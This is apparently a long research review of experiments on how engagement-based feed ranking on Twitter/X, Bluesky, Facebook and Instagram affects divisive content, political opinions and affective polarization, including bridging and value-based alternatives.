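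Researchers mostly compare ranked feeds with posts from the accounts people follow, because a comparison that ignores people's own choices can mislead. For example, many people once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

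A chronological feed doesn't show what a platform would be like without ranking. People discover accounts in the ranked feed and then follow them, so after a few years the chronological feed partly reflects what the ranking promoted earlier. Posts written to do well in the ranked feed also appear in the chronological one. Both effects probably make the two feeds more alike, so researchers who compare them would underestimate how much ranking amplifies divisive content.

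The chronological feed also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If the ranked feed adds angry posts from those accounts, it will look more hostile even if it keeps the posts from followed accounts in chronological order. A simple comparison of the two feeds can't separate the effect of adding posts from the effect of reordering them.

### Twitter in February 2023

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through an online crowd-work site between 11 and 27 February 2023. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and open Twitter several times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements.

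Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, usually about twenty, in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. For political tweets, they also said how far the tweet leaned left or right, whether its author expressed hostility to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 standard deviations would put the average tweet in the ranked feed above about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

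| Measure | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political center) | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings toward the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings toward their own side | +0.08 |
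| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The researchers registered in advance a hypothesis that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, since a company would presumably keep the version of its software that brings people back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

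Participants said they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

Readers might misjudge an author's anger, particularly when they dislike the author's politics. To check for this, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, which gave broadly the same results. A separate audit of Twitter by Paul Bouchaud and colleagues also found more emotional posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

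The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users in a 2020 national survey. In the sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Participants also answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, whereas people using Twitter scroll past most tweets. Their feelings toward each side were reactions to single tweets and may not have lasted.

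### A feed built from what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also tested what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent, and −1 if the participant did not want to see tweets like it. They then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

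This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets by people on the other side. The two feeds' tweets did not differ significantly in how they made participants feel about either side.

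Ranking posts by what people say they want could therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided. An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, however, found that ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from the user's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side partly by deliberate choice.

Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers tried breaking those ties in favor of tweets without hostility. The resulting feed had far less hostility and did not show users more tweets from their own side.

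The test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform that chooses from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outsiders cannot change Twitter's ranking to find out which part of it produces an effect, but anyone can build a feed on Bluesky, a similar social network where users choose which feeds to read. William Brady, who also led the 2021 research on outrage and social feedback, ran an experiment there with colleagues for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They randomly assigned 2,000 active US users, all of whom identified as Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election.

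The engagement-based feed took the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the previous day and week, then selected those similar to posts the participant had engaged with before.

The "diversified extremity" feed also started with popular posts, but changed how it ranked political ones. It ranked toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher, using scores from Google's Perspective API, a tool that estimates how human raters would judge a comment. It also lowered the rank of posts by "superposters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours (roughly the most active 1%).

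The chronological feed showed the newest posts first from a sample of Bluesky's general public stream, and its contents closely matched the mix of posts on the whole platform. It therefore resembles the random-sample baseline in the earlier table more than the Twitter study's chronological baseline, which showed posts from followed accounts.

The engagement-based feed contained more moral, emotional, political and toxic content than the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the largest increases were in moral outrage and political content, at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. A larger supply of political posts after the vote cannot explain this on its own, because the chronological feed drew on the same posts.

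It is less clear that the election caused the jump. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, partly because people were leaving X. In a sample of 2,862 frequent posters, those who had joined since the start of September expressed somewhat more outrage than earlier users, though their posts were no more toxic. Newcomers may also have liked and shared different posts, which would have changed what the engagement-based feed selected.

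A large relative increase can also be a modest change in a feed. In a May 2024 pilot, 2.9% of all sampled Bluesky posts were toxic, compared with 4.3% of the most-liked posts. That is a 49% relative increase, but only about 1.4 more toxic posts per hundred. The pilot is weak evidence by itself because the most-liked list contained only about ten toxic posts.

### What the redesigned feed changed

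The pilot also shows how gently the researchers adjusted the ranking. They used this formula:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) / (T + C)

T is the estimated probability that a post is toxic, C is the probability that it is constructive, and ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps very popular posts from dominating. The formula multiplies the popularity score of a purely toxic post by 0.965 and that of a purely constructive post by 1.02. A purely constructive post with about 690 likes would therefore tie with a purely toxic post with 1,000.

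In the main experiment, the redesigned feed showed less toxic, moral, negative and political content than the engagement-based feed, both before and after the election. A reviewer objected that a feed built to penalize toxic posts will almost automatically contain fewer of them. Brady and his colleagues replied that moral and emotional posts, such as an apology full of shame or a call to collective action, need not be toxic. The objection holds for toxicity, but the drop in moral content was not guaranteed.

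Some results were the opposite of what the redesign intended. Before the election, the redesigned feed contained more posts about social groups than the engagement-based one. It also showed slightly fewer constructive posts in both periods, although it was supposed to promote them. The researchers found two likely reasons for this second result. Superposters wrote more constructive and more toxic posts than other people on average, so ranking their posts lower removed both kinds. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based feed amplified.

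After the election, participants with the calmer feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed did.

### Behavior on Bluesky and the limits of the experiment

The feeds had no significant effect on how likely people were to post, like, share or comment on the kinds of content the researchers tracked. But such engagement was rare, so the study could have missed, for example, a 40% increase in how likely people were to engage with moral posts. For most kinds of content, Brady and colleagues could rule out only decreases of more than about 50–70% and increases of more than about 100–175%.

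Weekly logins did not differ either, but the researchers had required participants to log in twice a day. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a company would lose visits by adopting the redesigned feed.

Participants' impressions were a poor guide to what their feeds contained, so surveys about a platform's toxicity cannot replace collecting the posts. Before the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw more toxic posts than people with the chronological feed, but their estimate of the share of toxic posts on Bluesky was 3.75 percentage points lower. The engagement-based group did, however, come to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

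Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers tried to remove hate speech before building any of the feeds, so we can learn little from the experiment about the most extreme posts. The researchers also relied on software for their measurements, and it sometimes made mistakes. Their first classifier for posts about social groups agreed with human coders only 62% of the time, on a sample where guessing would have agreed about 50% of the time. They replaced it with a language model that agreed 80% of the time.

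Dropout is a smaller concern. Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 took part long enough to count as completing the study. Dropout was highest with the chronological feed, at 21.8%, and lowest with the redesigned feed, at 17.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results were similar when the researchers included people who had participated less.

### Posts that clash with users' values

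In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X's For You feed reflects what its users care about. They recruited 715 active users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to make the sample resemble the US population. Participants completed a survey based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which distinguishes 19 values such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds, and software estimated which values each post expressed.

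Posts from followed accounts generally matched users' values. The For You feed departed from this pattern: the more a post clashed with a user's values, the more likely X was to amplify it. According to an article by three of the researchers in Stuff, a South African technology site, X was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about caring for people, concern for those far away, being dependable or protecting nature. (The article says that the researchers compared posts with values expressed in users' own posts, whereas Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes a comparison with survey answers.)

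Software that detects values in short posts could easily make mistakes. Some of the same researchers tested a similar method in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. When they reranked a feed to favor a single value, participants could tell it from the engagement-ranked version 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the feed favored several values at once, participants could tell the difference 61.5% of the time. This suggests that the method detects something readers can also see, though it does so imprecisely.

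The value-based and engagement-based orders were unrelated on average, but their similarity varied widely. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so engagement ranking can sometimes match a person's chosen values fairly well.

Epstein and colleagues attribute the clash in the For You feed mainly to the large weight X gives replies, since participants often replied to posts that clashed with their values. But the researchers did not vary that weight, so the study does not test this explanation directly.

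### Why the clash was larger for Democrats

The misalignment between users' values and the posts X amplified was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio may be large just because the Republican figure is small, so it does not show how unpleasant either group's feed was.

The article in Stuff attributes the difference to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to, which would create a stronger feedback loop. But Epstein told 404 Media that he would need more research to explain the difference, and that X might simply contain more right-wing content.

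Another possibility, given the list of promoted values, is that the feed promotes tradition and security equally for everyone. Such a feed would clash more with users who care less about those values, and in the United States those users are more often Democrats. This could happen even if X learned nothing from anyone's replies. Comparing people who hold similar values but reply at different rates would help separate these explanations.

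### X's reply

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier responded publicly in a post on 18 August 2026, saying the finding was "no longer true" because the boost for friends' posts had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. He did not dispute the result for the study period.

Outsiders cannot check that figure because Bier did not define ragebait, name the baseline or publish any data. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says its reporter's own feed suggested otherwise, but this is only anecdotal evidence.

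Bier and the researchers could both be right, because the study's data were nearly two years old when he replied, and X had replaced its whole ranking system in January 2026. Researchers could test his claim by collecting For You and Following feeds again with the same kind of browser extension.

### Whether the engagement objective is the cause

| | Twitter, 2023 | Bluesky, 2024 | X, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
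| Participants | 806 | 2,000 | 715 |
| Ranked feed | The company's own | Built by the researchers | The company's own |
| Baseline | Newest posts from followed accounts | Posts sampled from the whole platform | The Following feed |
| Main judge of the posts | Readers | Software | Software |
| More common in the ranked feed | Anger, partisanship, hostility to the other side | Moral outrage, political and toxic posts | Posts that clash with the user's values |

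The studies found effects in the same direction on platforms with different owners and software. On Bluesky, the researchers wrote their own code, so a peculiarity of Twitter's code could not have produced the result there. But the sizes of the effects are not comparable, since one study reports standard deviations, another percentages and the third a correlation with values. They therefore cannot show whether ranking has become more or less divisive since 2023. The two studies from 2024 also took place around a presidential election, when political posts were unusually common.

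The Bluesky experiment gives the best evidence that selecting posts for engagement is enough to amplify contentious content. Its software selected posts largely by likes and by similarity to posts the user had liked, without X's large weight on replies. Amplification therefore doesn't require a high reply weight, though Bier's statement suggests that it made the problem worse on X.

Some of the effect arises before the final ranking, when the software gathers posts to rank. The redesigned Bluesky feed still contained more moral and emotional content than the platform as a whole, probably because it too started with popular posts. Posts from outside a participant's network were also consistently more toxic than posts from inside it, and at the peak 15.8% of them were toxic, compared with 10.0%. Changing the weights in the final score would leave much of this in place if the software kept gathering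 popular posts by strangers.

The experiment cannot show which of its corrections mattered most, because the redesigned feed penalized toxicity, promoted constructive posts and limited superposters at the same time. The evidence on X still lacks a test that randomly assigns users to different reply weights and changes nothing else. X could easily run one, since its staff already change the weights often. Bier's tenfold figure implies that the company has measured something similar, but X has not published the results.

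## Whether ranking changes what people think and feel

Experiments that changed people's feeds have shifted some of their opinions and feelings, mostly by small amounts. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds has not measurably changed how people feel about the other political side, but removing hostile political posts has made those feelings slightly warmer. Researchers disagree about how much experiments lasting a few weeks or months can show about the effects of many years of ranking.

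### What the experiments measure

A feed could change people's feelings, issue opinions, party identity or behavior, and any one of these can change without the others. Affective polarization concerns feelings, which researchers usually measure with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives supporters of their own party 75 degrees and supporters of the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Issue opinions are views on matters such as immigration or the war in Ukraine. Party identity is whether people consider themselves Democrats, Republicans or neither. Behavior includes how long people scroll, what they post and whom they follow.

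People's feelings about the other party and their views on policy can change independently. For example, someone can move to the right on immigration without feeling any colder toward Democrats.

Many of the results are given in standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. A shift of 0.03 would move them to about the 51st.

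### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

In the largest early test, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

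The researchers found no significant effect on participants' affective polarization, disagreement about issues or political knowledge. Two related experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, also left political attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Meta has cited this research as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume.

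### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's normal feed ranking, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which altered the comparison group's feed in this experiment.

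Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta data set, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped the experiment. They concluded that the temporary changes may explain much of the difference between the feeds.

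A rough calculation suggests they don't explain all of it. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. Undoing a 24% drop would raise that number to about 78, so ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content in normal times, but by about half as much. This is only an indication, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their dates do not match exactly.

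Other emergency measures could matter more for attitudes. The public has descriptions of only 12 of the 63, from a leaked congressional memo. Jackson (2024), who helped write the memo, explains in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Facebook demoted some posts in proportion to the probability, estimated by its software, that they were hate speech or incitement. A post with a 60% estimated probability of breaking the rules would lose 60% of its distribution. Facebook withdrew these demotions in early December and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The ranked feed was therefore probably less hateful than usual for much of the experiment, which would have made any benefit from leaving it harder to detect.

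According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stand by their methods and results and point out that they had warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their article also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues' criticism makes the experiment a weaker guide to Facebook's feed in ordinary times, but it does not show that the normal feed changes attitudes, because they measured what people saw and not what they believed. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* also criticizes academics' reliance on the platforms' own classifiers, because this makes the findings harder to replicate.

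### Turning ranking on and off on X

The Meta experiment tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. The researchers ran their experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. Of their US participants, 76% already used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

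The table shows the effects in standard deviations. For opinions, a positive number means a shift to the right.

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| All opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
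| Party identity and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

These shifts seem to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, ranking moved the two parties' supporters further apart on issues without measurably changing how they felt about each other.

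Turning ranking off had no effect, and a lack of data does not explain this. That half of the experiment had 3,759 participants, about three times as many as the 1,206 in the other half, and the results rule out a shift back to the left of anything close to 0.12 standard deviations.

### Why turning ranking off did not undo its effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed, and liberal posts about 3% more often. It also showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. People who turned ranking on started following more conservative activists.

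Suppose a user turns ranking on in July, follows six activists whose posts appear in the feed, and turns ranking off in September. This reorders the posts and removes those from accounts the user doesn't follow, but the user still follows the six activists, so the chronological feed includes all their new posts. Most people who were already using the ranked feed had probably followed accounts they found there long before the experiment began.

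The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds participants would have seen at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. Turning ranking off produced no comparable change.

Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to ranking. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than the other participants. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. A cleaner test would be to turn ranking on for a random half of chronological users, then turn it off and check whether their opinions moved back.

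Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. Followed accounts may also help explain this change, because deactivation removes them as well as the ranking.

This explanation weakens the Meta experiment as evidence that ranking never influenced Meta users' opinions. It gives less support to the claim that ranking makes people hate each other, because turning ranking on did not change affective polarization on X either. The experiment could still have missed a very small increase in polarization, about 0.03 standard deviations by a rough calculation from its published figures.

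The shift to the right could have happened without anyone at X intending it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says it may be a by-product of engagement ranking. In his view, the algorithm promoted the most engaging political content, which was more conservative at that time and place, and in another country it might favor the left. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. But they add that an earlier study found Twitter's ranking favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought Twitter.

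### Moving hostile posts up and down

Turning a company's ranking on or off changes many things at once, including the topics, authors and popularity of the posts people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), changed only the position of hostile political posts.

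The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's For You feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the average participant's feed.

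In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In another, it added more hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had a comparison group with an unaltered feed, and the changes lasted a week.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their comparison group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale and sadness by about 4 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when people saw more. These effects on mood had faded by the final survey, the day after the experiment.

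The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The plausible range for the warming is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The two experiments also produced effects of similar size, although one cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%. An extra hostile post from one's own side may have a larger effect than removing an ordinary one, or the similarity may be a coincidence. We therefore can't estimate the effect of X's own ranking by assuming that effects are proportional to changes in exposure.

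The experiment did not measurably change how long people spent on X or how often they posted, liked or reposted. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not draw more than moderate ones. This result counts against the idea that hostility increases engagement, at least for these users and this definition of hostility.

Piccardi and colleagues show that hostile posts can change feelings, and the exposure studies show that engagement ranking tends to show people more of these posts. It is therefore plausible that engagement ranking increases affective polarization a little. The most direct test, turning X's ranking on, did not detect an increase, so the effect is probably small over weeks.

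### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking favors posts valued by people on both sides of a divide. Suppose 40% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans would like one post, while 18% of each group would like another. If the two groups are the same size, the first post would get more likes overall, 22% against 18%. A simple bridging score could use the lower of each post's two percentages. The first post would then score 4 and the second 18, so the second would rank higher.

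X already uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, which adds notes written by users to misleading posts. The software generally displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. For ordinary posts, a platform could predict whether people on each side would approve, or look for qualities in the text that tend to help people get along, such as curiosity and compassion.

Bridging has drawbacks even when it works. Someone has to decide which divide to bridge, and a score based on whether both Democrats and Republicans like a post may not reduce hostility between religious groups. Bridging can also rank true and important posts low. Evidence of corruption by one party's leader might score badly just because that party's supporters dislike it.

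### Five rankers over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested such ideas by using a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of US users from September 2024 to February 2025. With the help of expert judges, the organizers chose three alternative ranking methods from those submitted by researchers, and they added two of their own. The analysis covered 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own ranking.

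| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position | Not significant |
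| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on topics of interest to the user from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, as they became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Their general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news.

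The results support bridging-based ranking less clearly than the project's aims might suggest. The effect of Diverse Approval, the ranker that best fits the strict definition of bridging, was not significant. Of the two rankers with significant effects, one also demoted hostile posts and the other only added news. But all five estimates were in the direction of less polarization, and the experiment was too small to detect differences between the rankers.

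The evidence also has statistical weaknesses. The main result only just passed the usual test for significance, and the researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes. Even if no ranker had any effect, ten such tests would produce an average of one false positive in every two studies. The first survey received 16,823 responses and the final one 3,739, although dropout rates did not differ noticeably between groups. However, an earlier experiment in which Facebook users subscribed to news from the other side found a reduction of 0.96 degrees. The similar results of the three experiments make chance a less likely explanation.

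### What the redesigned feeds cost

On average, the five rankers reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. The researchers do not know why use of X rose. If X's own ranking had already maximized time on the site, the new rankers should have reduced that time. X may therefore be able to make its feed less divisive without reducing the time people spend on it. X may also give more weight to replies or advertising income than to time spent, and the experiment did not establish whether those would fall.

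Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's newsletter post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this happened because the team had not tested the rankers on users beforehand, or because news about the other side may be "kind of a downer". The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones did not significantly worsen people's experience, which makes it the most promising of the five. The redesigned Bluesky feed, which also demoted toxic posts, did not reduce people's enjoyment of the site either.

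The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which Jason Burton and his colleagues found that simple changes to a ranking algorithm affected the beliefs people formed. Platforms may still avoid alternatives that threaten their income, and the researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary.

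### Ranking by chosen values

Value-based ranking orders posts by the values they express, and does not have to predict approval on each side of a divide. In the version from *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users decide how much weight to give each of Schwartz's 19 values. The calculation resembles X's score, with values in place of predicted actions:

score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post)

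Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 2 and dominance a weight of −1. A post that scores 3 for caring and 1 for dominance gets 5 points, while a post that scores 1 for caring and 4 for dominance gets −2.

The researchers did not test whether such feeds change anyone's attitudes. Because users found feeds based on several values harder to recognize, detailed settings may give people less control than they expect. Users could also choose values that make their feeds more one-sided, and a company or government could use the same method to impose its own values on everyone.

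A platform could also have a language model rank recommendations according to written instructions. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had three language models reorder YouTube's recommendations for 97 people's real viewing histories. When instructed only to personalize, the models made the lists more relevant but politically narrower. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before.

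The researchers then told the models to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial and extreme videos. All three models placed far fewer of these videos near the top. Their lists were less relevant than purely personalized ones but more relevant than YouTube's own. No viewers used the lists, so the study did not measure any effect on attitudes. Human raters agreed with only 62% of the software's decisions to label a video problematic.

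### Beliefs about other people

A feed might change what people believe about others without changing their own opinions. According to Northwestern University, the engagement-based feed on Bluesky made people's networks seem more hostile to the other party, most strongly after the election.

The effect on beliefs about toxic posts is harder to interpret because two accounts of the study contradict each other. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people with the engagement-based feed underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts. William Brady, who led the study, suggests this was because they also saw others object to the posts. But in Northwestern's announcement, Brady says the opposite, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg's version fits better with his explanation, and both accounts call the result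 surprising, which also fits Kellogg's version better.

Such mistaken beliefs could matter even if people's own feelings stay the same. Someone who thinks everyone on the other side hates them may avoid political conversations or see no point in compromise. The experiment was too short to test this.

### The case that algorithms matter little

Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or about 24 degrees in total. Much of that increase came before Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, so feed ranking cannot have started the trend. The 1.5-degree reduction in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is about a sixteenth of the total, so these experiments give little reason to think that changing the ranking would end the trend.

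Social networks may also divide people without a ranking algorithm. University of Amsterdam researchers Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tested this in a simulation for *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). They gave 500 simulated users political views and other characteristics drawn from a US election survey. A language model generated each user's posts, reposts and follows. The platform had no algorithm trained to maximize engagement.

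The simulated users still formed like-minded groups. A few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan accounts tended to attract more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, including a chronological feed and bridging-based ranking, but the results were modest at best. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme posts more prominent.

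The simulation suggests that people's choices about whom to follow and what to share can be enough to separate them. This fits the finding on X that followed accounts keep influencing what people see after ranking is removed. However, "polarization" in the simulation mostly refers to who follows whom and whose posts spread, not to whether users come to dislike each other more, so the simulation cannot contradict experiments on affective polarization.

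The simulated platform also selected posts to some extent, because posts with many reposts were more likely to reach strangers. Popularity therefore partly determined what users saw, as a ranking algorithm does on a real platform. A system with no trained algorithm can still amplify whatever people share most.

Simulated users are also an uncertain substitute for real ones. A language model told to behave like a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate the stereotype, and may have learned how people behave online partly from posts on ranked platforms. If so, the simulation could reproduce habits that ranking encouraged. Real users can also log off, and they have friends, jobs and other sources of news.

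### How to read a small effect

An average change of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone moved by 1.5 degrees, or that one person in twenty moved by 30 and nobody else moved. The second pattern would be much more worrying if the people who moved were already close to violence. Most of the experiments have too few participants to tell these patterns apart.

An effect can also be small because the experiment changed only part of what people saw. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge altered feeds on computers but not on phones, where most people use social media. If someone did two-thirds of their scrolling on a phone, the experiment changed only a third of what they saw. Changing all of it might have tripled the effect to about 4.5 degrees, though nobody knows whether the effect grows in proportion to the share of the feed that is changed.

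Researchers often express small effects as years of the national rise in polarization. Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with about two and a half years, and Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.1 degrees with about three. These comparisons give a sense of scale, but they can mislead because the national trend reflects lasting changes across a whole country, while an effect that depends on a particular feed may disappear when the old feed returns. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, since Piccardi and colleagues asked only about feelings toward the other party and Stray and colleagues measured the gap between feelings toward the two parties.

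One-time interventions, such as conversations with someone from the other party, reduce polarization more, by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect tends to wear off. A platform can keep a new ranking method running indefinitely and apply it to everyone at once, so even a small effect may be worth having, especially if it costs the company little.

It is less clear whether such an effect would keep growing. The project's newsletter calls the benefits "potentially compounding". But Stray and colleagues also argue that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so a six-month experiment probably captured its full effect on them. If both claims are right, any further growth would have to come from changes in other people, such as friends who share calmer posts or politicians who write them.

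### Years of exposure and whole networks

None of the experiments compares people who have used ranked feeds for years with similar people who never have. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, raised this point about the X study with Science Media Centre Spain. That study lasted seven weeks, which is fairly long for an experiment but too short to measure the effects of years on social media. Those effects could be much larger than those measured in the experiments, or about the same if people adjust quickly and then stop changing.

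Randomized experiments also usually assume that changing one person's feed does not affect anyone in the comparison group. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) questions whether such assumptions hold on social media, where people are connected and their reactions affect what others see. Suppose Maria gets a calmer feed and shares fewer insults. Her friend Tom, who is in the comparison group, then sees fewer insults too. This shrinks the difference between Maria and Tom, so the researchers underestimate the calmer feed's effect.

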